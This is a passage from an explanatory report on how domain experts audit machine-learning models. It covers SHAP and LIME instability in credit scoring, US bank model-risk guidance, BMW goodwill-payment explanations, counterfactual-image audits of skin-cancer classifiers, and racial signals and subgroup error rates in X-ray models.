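Bhatt and colleagues point to research that traces LIME's fragility to this sampling. LIME draws the copies at random, so two runs on the same applicant can produce different weights. The result also depends on how many copies it makes and how close they are to the original. For example, suppose a model's predicted risk jumps when income falls below $30,000, and an applicant earns $31,000. If all the copies have incomes within $500 of the applicant's, none crosses the threshold and income gets no weight. If they range over $5,000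 in each direction, income looks important.

A surprising LIME explanation may come from the sampling rather than a problem with the model. An analyst can easily check this by rerunning LIME with a new sample and different settings. If the surprising result disappears, it is weak evidence about the model.

Shapley values can be unstable too. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 models to predict credit card defaults among 30,000 customers in Taiwan. The models differed only in their random starting point and were almost equally accurate, with AUCs between 0.774 and 0.781. Lin and Wang then ranked the 79 features in each model by their total SHAP values.

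The credit limit ranked first in 96 of the 100 models and second in the other four. An eight-month payment delay in April always ranked last, unsurprisingly, since only two of the 30,000 customers had one. The middle of the ranking varied much more. One feature, the use of revolving credit in August, took 25 different positions between 15th and 61st. A summary statistic would have hidden this variation, since Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.98 for the full set of features.

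This matters because American lenders have to give refused applicants specific reasons. If a lender retrains its model, a feature from the middle of the ranking might become a leading reason or stop being one, even though the model is no more accurate. But Lin and Wang ranked features across all customers, so their results don't show how often the reasons for one person's refusal would change.

Some of this instability comes from the models. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points out that SHAP values can be stable only if the model is. The values add up to the prediction, so if two nearly identical applicants get very different predictions, at least one of their SHAP values must differ. In one of the paper's examples, people of almost the same age have SHAP values with opposite signs. The paper recommends looking at the values for many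 cases together, as the analyst in the phone number example would need to do.

The type of model may also affect how consistent SHAP rankings are. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026), a fraud-detection study, found that rankings on different samples of the test data agreed almost perfectly for a model built from decision trees (W = 0.99), but only moderately for two kinds of neural network (about 0.5). Each model needed its own version of SHAP, so differences between the versions could account for part of the gap.

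### The rules for reviewing bank models

American banks were reviewing models long before SHAP existed. Data scientists in finance told Bhatt and colleagues in interviews that all their machine-learning models had to pass an internal audit, partly because of the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7). The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance in 2011.

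The main principle of SR 11-7 is "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. The regulators thought this required incentives, competence and influence. For example, a risk analyst may understand a model's faults but have no influence if the data scientists can ignore the analyst's report.

The regulators also saw a problem with relying on a model's users to challenge it, because users are less likely to question results that benefit them. A loan officer who earns a commission on each loan might contest the model's refusals but not its approvals. The regulators therefore wanted people with no stake in the outcome to do most of the checking, or at least to review others' checks critically.

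SR 11-7 divides the checking, which it calls validation, into three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness** concerns the model's design. Reviewers examine the data, the assumptions and the choice of variables, and test whether small changes in the inputs cause unexpectedly large changes in the output. Organization A's review of Shapley values belongs here.
- **Ongoing monitoring** checks that the model still works as customers, products and markets change. It includes keeping track of overrides. If experts override a model often, or if their overrides consistently improve the results, the model probably needs revision.
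- **Outcomes analysis** compares predictions with what happened. In back-testing, for instance, reviewers compare the model's forecasts with actual outcomes from a period that the developers did not use to build it.

These parts can catch different faults. The phone number might pass a back-test on old files but fail a review of where the data came from. Another model might have sensible variables and still underestimate defaults in a recession, which outcomes analysis would show.

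The OCC bulletin *Model Risk Management* (17 April 2026) rescinded SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued its replacement, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which keeps effective challenge and all three parts of validation. The guidance also mentions interpretability measures, which would include SHAP, as a way to assess conceptual soundness when a theoretical review is impractical.

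In other respects the new guidance is looser. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law. Under the 2011 text, banks were supposed to review each model at least once a year, while the new one lets the frequency vary. The new guidance also drops the advice on tracking overrides. This is a loss for expert audits, because a record of overrides and their results is one of the few ways to find out whether the experts were right.

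The new guidance still covers conventional credit models like those Organization A explains, but it excludes generative AI and AI agents. In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework mainly for those systems. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no new requirements for banks.

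### Should explanations match expert intuition?

For many organisations in Bhatt and colleagues' study, using explanations successfully depended mainly on minimising the gap between the model's explanation and the expert's intuition. An organisation can do this by correcting the model or persuading the expert. It can also switch to an explanation method whose results the expert prefers, but this doesn't change the model.

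Switching methods is a problem because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, human judgement measures only plausibility. An organisation that picks its method by expert approval will tend to end up with plausible explanations, whether or not they are faithful.

Organisations can choose in this way because explanation methods can disagree about the same prediction. In the loan example, another reasonable method would start with all three facts, remove one at a time and record how far the prediction falls.

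| Fact | Shapley value | Fall when the fact is removed |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 13 | 6 |
| Second phone number | 9 | 2 |
| Low income | 8 | 8 |

Both columns are calculated correctly from the same model. Missed payments and the second phone number carry much of the same information for this model, so removing either changes little if the other remains. The Shapley values divide this shared effect between them.

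A loan officer who saw both columns might well prefer the removal method, because it gives the phone number almost no weight and ranks the two sensible reasons highest. A bank that chose its method for that reason would hide the fault the risk analyst found.

Organization A had a better reason to prefer Shapley values to LIME, which is that LIME's explanations can change with the random sample. Such explanations are unreliable even if experts like them. The mismatch with intuition is weaker evidence against LIME, since some of the models may have behaved unexpectedly.

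The main argument for comparing explanations with intuition anyway is that a surprising explanation can expose a faulty model. Bhatt and colleagues describe a company, Organization B, that analyses videos of drivers' faces. Heat maps showed that its model for detecting raised cheeks relied on the mouth. People usually raise their cheeks when they smile, so the model could often be correct without using the cheeks. Relying on the mouth was acceptable in the company's smile detector.

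This argument works when the surprising finding passes further checks. The explanation should stay roughly the same when somebody runs the method again, and the feature should affect the model's output. A data scientist could test the phone number feature without relying on any explanation method, by adding a second number to a few hundred applications that lack one, changing nothing else, and seeing whether the predictions rise.

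The expert also needs a good reason to think that the pattern will fail in use. The analyst in the example knows how the phone numbers got into the files. A loan officer who merely feels that phone numbers should not matter has a much weaker case, given Kahneman and Klein's doubts about intuition in lending. Unexpected features sometimes predict default well, and a model limited to the features a human would use might miss them.

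Agreement between the explanation and the expert is harder to interpret. It counts in the model's favour only if the expert would probably have disliked a faulty model's explanation, and choosing an explanation method because experts agree with it makes that less likely. In SR 11-7, regulators made a similar point about benchmarking, in which a bank compares its model with another model or data source. They counted a close match as evidence for the model but warned banks not to take false comfort from it. They added that a mismatch does not prove the model wrong, because the benchmark is also a prediction. An expert's judgement is a prediction too, so an expert's disagreement does not prove the model wrong either.

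### Goodwill payments at BMW

Carmakers sometimes pay for repairs after the warranty has run out, to keep customers loyal. *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions* (Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that helps BMW's assessors decide on these goodwill payments. In earlier data on about 689,000 requests, fixed rules could settle only about half, and assessors had to examine the rest. The model recommends what share of the cost BMW should pay, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, based on facts such as the car's age, mileage and service history.

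Haas and colleagues wanted the assessor and the model to reach decisions independently. If the decisions differ, the assessor can read an explanation and decide whether to change their mind. A second group of domain experts, made up of business specialists, internal auditors and managers, checks that the model follows the company's goodwill strategy. Two of the researchers worked at BMW, which funded the study.

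The team first asked 36 assessors, other domain experts and IT specialists which kinds of explanation would be useful. It then built explanations with a version of SHAP and surveyed 23 people about them. The most popular design was a written explanation that ranked the features without giving exact amounts. The researchers had expected the business specialists, auditors and managers to want an overall view of the model, but these groups also preferred to examine individual cases. This preference is risky for an auditor because a pattern like the one with the phone number may look harmless in a single case.

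The typical respondent agreed that the explanation increased their trust, would lead them to follow the model's suggestion, and would help them finish faster. Haas and colleagues report no significant difference between the groups, but this is weak evidence that the groups did not differ, because two of the three had only six members.

More importantly, the survey measured what people thought of the explanations, not whether the explanations improved their decisions. An explanation that persuades someone to follow a suggestion helps only if the suggestion is right. Haas and colleagues warn that greater trust could lead assessors to rely too heavily on the model, and suggest monitoring assessors' decisions for automation bias. They also tested the explanations for faithfulness and stability, and report that the method passed. Those tests are better evidence about the explanations than the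 survey is, but they do not show that the recommendations are good.

The recommendations are especially hard to judge here because a goodwill decision has no correct answer to compare it with. BMW can see how a customer behaves after receiving half the repair cost, but not how the same customer would have behaved after receiving all of it. The model learned from assessors' past decisions, so when today's assessors find its reasons sensible, they may only be recognising their own habits, including bad ones. The explanations helped somewhat with this. Haas and colleagues noticed that being able to analyse the model's recommendations led staff to discuss possible biases in the human decisions.

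## Dermatologists auditing skin-cancer classifiers

The usual explanation of an image classifier's prediction is a heat map, also called a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most affected the prediction. An explanation of a credit model can list named inputs, such as income or missed payments, but an image classifier's inputs are the colour values of thousands of pixels, and a single pixel means nothing to an expert.

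### What heat maps leave out

Heat maps are useful for questions about location. Engineers at Organization B, the driver-monitoring company, learned from them that its detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth. But the engineers could examine only one video at a time, and Bhatt and colleagues report that the company found no useful way to combine heat maps across 100 million frames. Averaging them pixel by pixel produces a blur because a driver's mouth can appear anywhere in the frame, whereas explanations for loan applicants can be averaged because income is always the same input. The company considered using software to group similar heat maps, but people would still have had to work out what each group showed.

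Organization B partly avoided the problem in drowsiness detection by training a separate model for each sign that experts considered important, such as closed eyes or yawning, and combining the results with a simple model. An expert can follow how the simple model combines the results, but not how the other models detect each sign.

In skin images, even an accurate heat map may reveal little about what a classifier uses. A mole's darkness, range of colours and pigment pattern all occupy the same pixels, so if the map highlights the mole, the classifier could be using any of them. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues tried three heat-map methods on a skin-cancer classifier. They learned only that it might focus on the mole, and that finding depended on the method.

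A heat map doesn't give the reason for a classification, so the person reading it has to supply one. *Skin Lesion Classification Through Test Time Augmentation and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that this invites confirmation bias, because people tend to assume the classifier uses the same features they would. Researchers still ask dermatologists to review heat maps. In *DVM-SLC* (2026), the review covered one case from each of 11 diagnoses, and the paper cautions that the results are not quantitative evidence even of whether the heat maps highlight the right place.

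### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have to differ for the model to give a different output. A bank might tell an applicant, for example, that it would have approved the loan if their income had been $5,000 higher. Bhatt and colleagues define the counterfactual as the solution to this problem:

min d(x, c) subject to f(x) ≠ f(c)

Here x is the original input, c is the counterfactual, f gives the classifier's decision and d measures the distance between two inputs. The solution is the input closest to x that gets a different decision.

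Bhatt and colleagues point out that the same formula describes adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier. In an image, such a change can be invisible. A simplified classifier might multiply each colour value by a weight and add up the results. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, since each pixel has one for red, one for green and one for blue. If changing any value by the smallest possible step moves the log odds of melanoma by 0.00001, then changing every value by one step in the right direction adds about 1.5, which raises a predicted risk of 33% to 69%.

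A dermatologist would see no difference between those two images. An expert audit therefore needs a counterfactual that looks like a real photograph and differs from the original in ways a person can see and name.

### How the audit worked

In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), DeGrave and colleagues used counterfactual images to audit five classifiers meant to distinguish melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from harmless growths that resemble it.

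| Classifier | Origin |
|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of an academic classifier known for "dermatologist-level" performance |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic classifier; a later version gained approval for use in Europe |
| Scanoma | Smartphone app |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Smartphone app |
| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller rebuild of the winner of a 2020 competition |

The developers of some other well-known systems declined to share their models. All five classifiers date from 2023 or earlier, so the findings may not apply to current products.

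The team used 889 ordinary clinical photographs and 20,260 dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. It also tested the classifiers on 282 clinical photographs that could not have been in their training data, and all five performed poorly.

**Generating the images.** The team trained a generative adversarial network, which consists of two competing neural networks. The generator alters photographs, while the discriminator tries to tell altered photographs from real ones. Training minimises the generator's loss, which has three parts:

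L = L(realism) + L(target) + 3 × L(similarity)

The realism term is high when the discriminator recognises the altered images. The target term is high when the classifier's output for an altered image is far from the one requested. The similarity term is high when the generator cannot turn the altered image back into something close to the original. An earlier version of the method gave the similarity term a weight of 100, and the team lowered it until people could see the changes. Each classifier needed its own generator for each of the two image collections, which made ten generators, and each took between a week and a month to train.

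For every photograph, the generator produced a "benign" version, with a target output of 0.05, and a "malignant" version, with a target of 0.95. Dermatologists compared the two versions with each other. If the generator blurs everything it produces, both versions will be blurred, so dermatologists won't mistake the blur for a difference that matters to the classifier.

The team kept a photograph only if, for all five classifiers, its two versions fell on opposite sides of the decision threshold and neither of two dermatologists saw obvious flaws in them. This left 92 clinical photographs, and the team used 100 dermoscopic images to get a similar number. The five classifiers gave 960 pairs in total. These pairs are not a random sample of skin lesions, because the team excluded a lesion if even one generator produced an unsuitable pair.

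Two board-certified dermatologists, each with six years of experience, examined the image pairs independently. Both were study authors, but they did not know which version was which or which classifier the images came from. For each pair, they first chose the image that looked more like melanoma, then described each difference in their own words and recorded which image showed more of it.

After each dermatologist completed 100 pairs, the team merged similar descriptions into a menu, so that "skin lines more prominent" and "more skin lines" became one entry. The dermatologists could still type new descriptions. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so all 960 would take each person roughly 24 hours.

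**Counting.** A reading is one dermatologist's assessment of one pair. For each classifier and each feature, the team calculated:

score = readings that report the difference in a given direction / all readings

For example, two dermatologists who each assess 100 pairs produce 200 readings. If they find the lesion darker in the malignant version in 120 readings and in the benign version in 16, the scores are 60% and 8%. The team assigned a feature a direction if one score was at least twice the other, so here it would conclude that darker lesions push the classifier towards "malignant".

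The score measures how often dermatologists noticed a change, not how much the change affects the classifier. A faint change could have a large effect and still receive a low score.

### What the classifiers responded to

| Status among dermatologists | Feature | Effect on the classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Also used by dermatologists | Darker lesion | More malignant, with one exception |
| | More colours in the lesion | Usually more malignant |
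| | Irregular network of pigment | More malignant for three classifiers, in dermoscopic images |
| | Blue-white veil over the lesion | More malignant, especially for SIIM-ISIC |
| Considered irrelevant | Pink tint across the image | More benign or more malignant, depending on the classifier |
| Unclear | Brown spots on surrounding skin | More benign or more malignant, depending on the classifier |
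| | Hair | Usually more benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant in clinical ones |
| | Darker surrounding skin | More malignant, in clinical images |

The dermatologists reported a darker lesion in most pairs, more often than any other difference. The classifiers usually rated darker lesions as more malignant, but ModelDerm rated them as more benign in dermoscopic images, a type that was not in its training data. It missed one melanoma that it would apparently have classified as malignant if the lesion had been lighter.

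Other errors were easier to excuse. Scanoma wrongly flagged a harmless lesion partly because it was dark and had an irregular pigment network. The dermatologists on the team said they would have biopsied it for the same reason.

A pink tint probably comes from the lighting or the camera's colour balance, and the team thought the classifiers almost certainly should not depend on such things. To check this finding without a generator, the team shifted the colours of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and ran the classifiers again. As in the dermatologists' readings, a pinker image made DeepDerm's predictions more benign and Scanoma's more malignant. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. This is the best-supported result in the study because it doesn't depend on the generator or on what two people happened to notice.

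The unclear features show how hard it can be to tell whether a pattern is spurious. Brown spots may indicate sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma, but no established guideline for diagnosing melanoma includes them. DeGrave's doctoral thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), which contains a revised text of the study, cites later evidence that sun damage is more common around melanomas than around harmless moles. A classifier trained to ignore the spots because the guidelines omit them might have lost a useful signal.

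Darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference in clinical photographs. Earlier research had found that skin classifiers perform worse on dark skin, and the preprint presented the audit as insight into how this bias arises. It acknowledged, however, that the darkening could reflect either skin tone or lighting. The team later changed the brightness of the photographs in three ways, but the conclusions varied with the method. The thesis therefore only suggests several ways the bias might arise.

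The dermatologists usually agreed with the classifiers about which image in a pair looked more malignant. They agreed most with Scanoma, even though other classifiers were more accurate. A clinic that chose the classifier its dermatologists agreed with most could therefore have ended up with a less accurate one.

### Two reviewers and ten generators

The two dermatologists usually agreed on whether a feature mattered and in which direction, but they differed in how often they reported it. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that SIIM-ISIC responds to a blue-white veil, but small differences between scores mean little. DeGrave adds that experts with other training might notice different features and group the descriptions differently.

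Reviewers can also differ greatly in what they accept as realistic. In *Synthetic Melanoma Image Generation and Evaluation Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2026), two dermatologists tried to tell real melanoma images from synthetic ones. One accepted 9% of the synthetic images as real and the other 46%. In the audit, either reviewer could exclude an image, so a strict reviewer could have strongly influenced which lesions remained.

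Adding more dermatologists would make the counts steadier, but it would not reveal features that dermatologists generally cannot see or describe. Some X-ray models use such features.

The generator can also mislead reviewers. In the earlier version of the method, the discriminator compared each "malignant" image with real images that the classifier had classified as malignant. This encouraged the generator to add any feature those images shared, whether or not the classifier used it. To demonstrate the problem, DeGrave and colleagues took a classifier trained on images without red dots and added a red dot to every melanoma image in the generator's training data. The old generator altered the dot when it made an image look more benign or malignant, so a dermatologist would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on it. When the team changed the discriminator to compare altered images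 with real images of every kind, the new generator did not alter the dot.

That test rules out one kind of error, but the generator may also fail to alter a feature that affects the classifiers' output. DeGrave suspects that generators of this type rarely alter the size of a lesion, so the low scores for size are weak evidence that the classifiers ignore it. The method also changes several features at once and does not show how they interact.

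### Audits of classifiers with known answers

An audit method is easier to trust if it gives the right answer for a classifier whose workings are already known. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tried to set up such a test in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. They trained a diffusion model, which builds images out of random noise, with seven settings for the features on a checklist dermatologists use. To audit a classifier, they raised one setting from 0 to 1, kept the others fixed and recorded the change in the classifier's output.

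Rahman and colleagues then trained classifiers to detect a single feature and checked whether the audit identified it. The first attempt failed because the audit indicated that a classifier trained to detect a blue-white veil responded mainly to blood vessels and pigmentation. They traced this to their training data, in which veils were so rare that the images labelled "high veil" and "low veil" differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil but by 1.22 in blood vessels. The classifier had probably learned to detect the other features, as the audit indicated, so the expected answer was probably wrong.

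The team then matched the training images so that they differed mainly in the intended feature. The audit identified the right feature in all 16 new classifiers, which covered four features. The team set the rules for this test after the first one failed, which makes the result somewhat less convincing.

Rahman and colleagues also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled melanoma labels, which left nothing real to learn about melanoma. If the team had only looked for the setting with the largest effect, it would have accepted four of the 18 as pigmentation detectors. An auditor therefore needs to know how strongly a classifier trained on shuffled labels responds before concluding that a real one relies on a feature. DeGrave and colleagues did not make this comparison.

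The new results still support the main finding. Raising the pigmentation setting increased the melanoma score of all 15 classifiers trained on one image collection and all six trained on another. The effect, relative to the normal spread of each classifier's outputs, was about four times as large as in classifiers trained on shuffled labels. In the group of 15, the log odds rose by an average of 3.12, enough to raise a predicted risk from 10% to 72%. Changing the colour alone also affected the predictions.

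The settings did not work independently, however. According to a separate program trained on expert labels, the pigmentation setting changed the blue-white veil by 7.2 standard deviations and pigmentation itself by only 3.2. Further analysis suggested that the veil accounted for little of the effect on the melanoma score, but it could not rule out a contribution from features the program did not measure. No dermatologist examined the images, so none had the chance to notice such features.

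### Experts and altered images in 2026

Other recent studies have given experts a narrower task than DeGrave and colleagues did. In *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (2026), three pathologists compared original and altered tissue images and ticked the features they saw on a prepared checklist. A checklist makes answers easier to compare but is less likely to uncover unexpected features. For example, a standard list of melanoma signs would have given the dermatologists nowhere to record a pink tint.

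In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), radiologists rated how realistic the altered mammograms looked. The researchers did not compare the classifier's predictions for the original and altered images, because they thought this would reveal little about what the classifier had learned. The ratings are therefore evidence about the image generator, but do not show what the classifier relies on.

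Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, alter images without a generator, arguing that a generator explains one opaque model with another and makes it hard to tell which of the two a change reflects. For each image the classifier considers diseased, their program first finds a small set of pixels that is enough to produce that result. To explain a "healthy" result, it finds the most similar diseased image and shifts the pixel values in a small area of the healthy image towards those in the diseased image's set. If necessary, it enlarges the area until the classifier changes its decision or the program runs out of options. They tested the method on 277 skin images and 560 brain scans, and report that the altered images stayed closer to the originals than those from generators.

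Kelly and colleagues argue that an audit does not need realistic images. If a small change that looks nothing like disease makes a classifier report disease, the audit has exposed a fault. This argument is good when the aim is to test whether a classifier is fragile, but weaker when dermatologists are asked to describe what the classifier has learned, because they may have no name for an unrealistic patch of pixels. A method that alters small areas is also less likely to reveal that a classifier responds to a tint across the whole image.

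## X-ray models that use signals radiologists do not see

Some X-ray models respond to signals that radiologists cannot see even when they look for them, unlike the pink tint that dermatologists could see once they had two versions of a photograph to compare. One such model detected causes of knee pain that the standard severity grade misses. Others can recognise a patient's race, which could make their errors affect some groups more than others without any visible sign.

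### Predicting pain instead of the radiologist's grade

Radiologists usually grade knee osteoarthritis, a disease that damages the joint, from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, based on how the knee looks in an X-ray. Ziad Obermeyer of UC Berkeley points out in the slides *Algorithms Can Fight Bias* that the original research behind the scale, from the 1950s, studied coal miners in Lancashire and did not mention their race or sex.

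Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same X-ray grade. The cause could be outside the knee, such as stress, which would call for psychological or social support. It could also be damage inside the knee that the grade misses, which would call for physiotherapy, medication or surgery.

In 2021, a team that included Obermeyer and the computer scientist Jure Leskovec tested these explanations by training a neural network on knee X-rays. A model trained to predict radiologists' grades would miss whatever radiologists miss, so the team trained its model to predict the pain that patients reported in each knee. Obermeyer describes this approach as "listen to the patient" rather than "learn from the radiologist".

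The data covered 4,172 Americans who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. The team trained the model on 2,877 of them and tested it on the other 1,295. Patients rated their pain on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower scores meant more pain. Black patients scored 10.6 points lower on average than the other patients, nearly all of whom were white.

To find out how much of this gap each severity measure accounted for, the team fitted the formula:

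pain score = a + b × (1 if the patient is Black, otherwise 0) + c × severity

Here b is the gap that remains between Black and other patients whose knees are equally severe on that measure.

| Severity measure in the formula | Remaining gap (points) | Share of gap accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 | 9% |
| Model's score | 6.1 | 43% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the two shares, 3–16% and 33–56%, do not overlap. The model's score also accounted for more of the pain gaps than the grade did, both by income (32% against 16%) and by education (30% against 8%).

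### What an audit against the grade would have found

When the team sorted this model's scores into five categories of the same sizes as the radiologists' five grades, the two matched for only 49% of knees. A hospital that audited the model against those grades would have counted the other 51% as errors.

As a check on its methods, the team trained a model to predict the grade itself. That model accounted for 87% of the variation in radiologists' grades. It would have done well in the audit, but it would also have learned to overlook whatever the grade leaves out.

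Patients' later reports suggest that many of the differences between the first model's score and the grade were useful. Among patients who started with the same level of pain, those whose score was one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at a later visit. Adding the grade to the score did not detectably improve the team's predictions of current pain.

Explanations would not have settled the matter. A heat map showed that the model responded to the joint and its surroundings, where a radiologist would also look, but not what it found there. The grade and 18 other features that radiologists record accounted for 73% of the variation in the model's score, and the team could not identify what explained the rest. A reviewer who insisted on a recognisable reason for the score might have rejected the model.

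The radiologists may still have graded every knee correctly, because the grade measures visible osteoarthritis while the model predicts pain. It would be a mistake to treat the grade as a complete measure of what makes a knee hurt.

The model's score accounts for only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. If doctors used the score in place of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for replacement surgery would rise from 11% to 22%. The study could not show whether those additional patients would benefit from surgery.

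### Expert labels as ground truth

The knee study is a leading example in the case against using experts' judgements as the correct answers for medical models. *Machine learning for healthcare that matters* argues that this practice makes current clinical performance a ceiling and carries over clinicians' biases. It recommends predicting objective outcomes such as death, or outcomes that matter to patients, such as pain. (It also says the knee model eliminated racial disparities, which is too strong, because more than half of the gap remained.)

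Outcome data can also mislead. The pneumonia model learned its dangerous asthma rule from accurate records of who died. Such data can be scarce, too. Hospitals store plenty of X-rays with radiologists' interpretations, but Obermeyer notes that X-rays paired with patients' own reports of pain are much harder to find.

Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021) reports that Leskovec concluded "the pain is in the knee" because the model used only X-rays. That is not enough to show it, since the model might have recognised Black patients from their X-rays and predicted more pain for them. The team found that the score still predicted pain among patients of the same race, income and education, so it reflects more than race, but race could still account for part of the 43%.

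The best evidence on this point comes from a version of the model that the team trained without any Black patients. It could not have learned that Black patients report more pain, yet it accounted for about 20% of the racial gap, 2.3 times as much as the grade did. Versions trained on equally large but diverse datasets accounted for an average of 4.9 times as much as the grade. The team credits the diversity of the data for the difference, though recognition of race could also explain some of it.

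### Models that recognise race

A year later, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, showed that models can recognise a patient's race from medical images. They trained models to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category and not as genetic ancestry. In three large collections of chest X-rays, the AUC for identifying Black patients was between 0.94 and 0.99. It stayed between 0.96 and 0.98 when they tested a model on a collection from a different hospital. Models also recognised race from chest CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the hand and neck.

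The team then tested simple explanations by trying to predict race from a suspected cause alone, and from images with that cause removed. A low AUC in the first test or a high AUC in the second counts against the explanation.

| Suspected cause | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from these alone | 0.61 |
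| Disease | Predict race from diagnoses alone | 0.61 or less |
| Disease | Use only X-rays with no abnormal finding | 0.91–0.95 |
| Bone density | Limit the brightness of the X-ray | 0.94–0.96 |
| Several causes together | Predict race from age, sex, disease and body size | 0.65 |

However, disease may play some part, because the AUC was only 0.75 when the team trained a model on data with an equal distribution of diseases.

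The models could also recognise race from heavily degraded images. They usually performed nearly as well with only one ninth of an X-ray, and they did better than chance even at 4 by 4 pixels. In another test, the team filtered out everything except fine detail, until its radiologists could not tell that the image was an X-ray. The model still recognised race.

Gichoya and colleagues relied on a general belief among radiologists that they can't identify a patient's race from an X-ray. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this belief in *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* by asking three radiologists to judge race from 480 chest X-rays. The radiologists did only slightly better than chance. The team also examined CheXzero, a diagnostic model trained on X-rays and their reports without race labels. A simple classifier using CheXzero's internal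 representation of the images identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78.

Researchers still disagree about where the signal comes from. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that heart ultrasound models predicted age and sex well across hospitals but race less accurately, apparently through other characteristics that differ between racial groups. Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Black and White*, also attribute race prediction from chest X-rays to confounders, and *RadDiff* (2026) concludes that the confounders are largely non-biological. If the signal comes from how hospitals take the images, standardising the procedure could weaken it. Until then, a diagnostic model could use the signal whatever its source.

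### Why looking at the images is not enough

Suppose doctors at one hospital had missed pneumonia more often in Black patients, so that its records label too many of them healthy. A model trained on those records could learn to lower its pneumonia score when it detects signals in an X-ray that the patient is Black. A radiologist reviewing the model would see the X-ray, the score and perhaps a heat map over the lungs. None of these would reveal the fault, because radiologists cannot see the racial signals, and a heat map over the lungs is what they would expect for pneumonia.

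*Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines underdiagnosis as falsely classifying a sick patient as healthy. This error is especially harmful because it can leave the patient without treatment.

A diagnostic model's ability to recognise race does not prove that it uses race to diagnose. Gichoya and colleagues write that models "appear to make use of this capability", but acknowledge that their study established no new differences in diagnostic performance. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) describes earlier research in which diagnostic models contained about as much racial information as a model trained on everyday photographs. This suggests that learning to diagnose added little or no reliance on race.

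Sutariya and Petersen also tried to reduce the racial signal by cropping X-rays to the area around the lungs. On images from another hospital, the AUC for predicting race from the model's internal representation fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while diagnostic AUC barely changed. On images from the original hospital, cropping did not reduce racial information, so cropping is at best a partial remedy.

Researchers are now asking the same question about other kinds of data. *Bias in vital signs* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026) looks for demographic information in tissue slides and treats finding it as a reason to test whether models use it.

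### Comparing errors between groups

Subgroup testing means calculating a model's error rates separately for groups of patients, such as those of different races, sexes or ages. It can find harm that a review of individual images would miss. Yang and colleagues did this for CheXzero on 666 chest X-rays. For three findings, the model's overall accuracy was similar to or better than that of radiologists, but its rate of missed disease differed more between groups than theirs did.

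A model can have different error rates across groups even if it ranks patients equally well in every group. In this invented example, the model flags any patient who scores at least 45.

| | Scores of sick patients | Scores of healthy patients | Sick patients missed | Healthy patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50, 60, 70, 80 | 30, 40, 45, 55 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Group B | 30, 40, 50, 60 | 10, 20, 25, 35 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

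Group B's scores are all 20 points lower. This leaves the AUC the same in both groups (0.94), but the model misses half of the sick patients in group B. Lowering that group's threshold to 25 would give both groups the same error rates without retraining the model.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 117 chest X-ray models. Within each of the two hospitals for which race records were available, no model had a statistically significant racial difference in AUC, but false alarm rates differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. At the first hospital, the typical gap between the racial groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding.

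Among patients under 40 at that hospital, the models typically flagged 28 of 100 X-rays without the finding for White patients and 13 for Hispanic patients. They also detected the finding less often in Hispanic patients, in 50 of 100 affected X-rays compared with 70 for White patients, so fewer false alarms did not mean better care. However, differences in detection rates were not statistically significant at either hospital as a whole, and the study could have missed moderate differences in AUC. Pre-training on racially balanced images did not remove the gap in false alarms. The researchers suggest examining the threshold before retraining a model, but they did not test separate thresholds.

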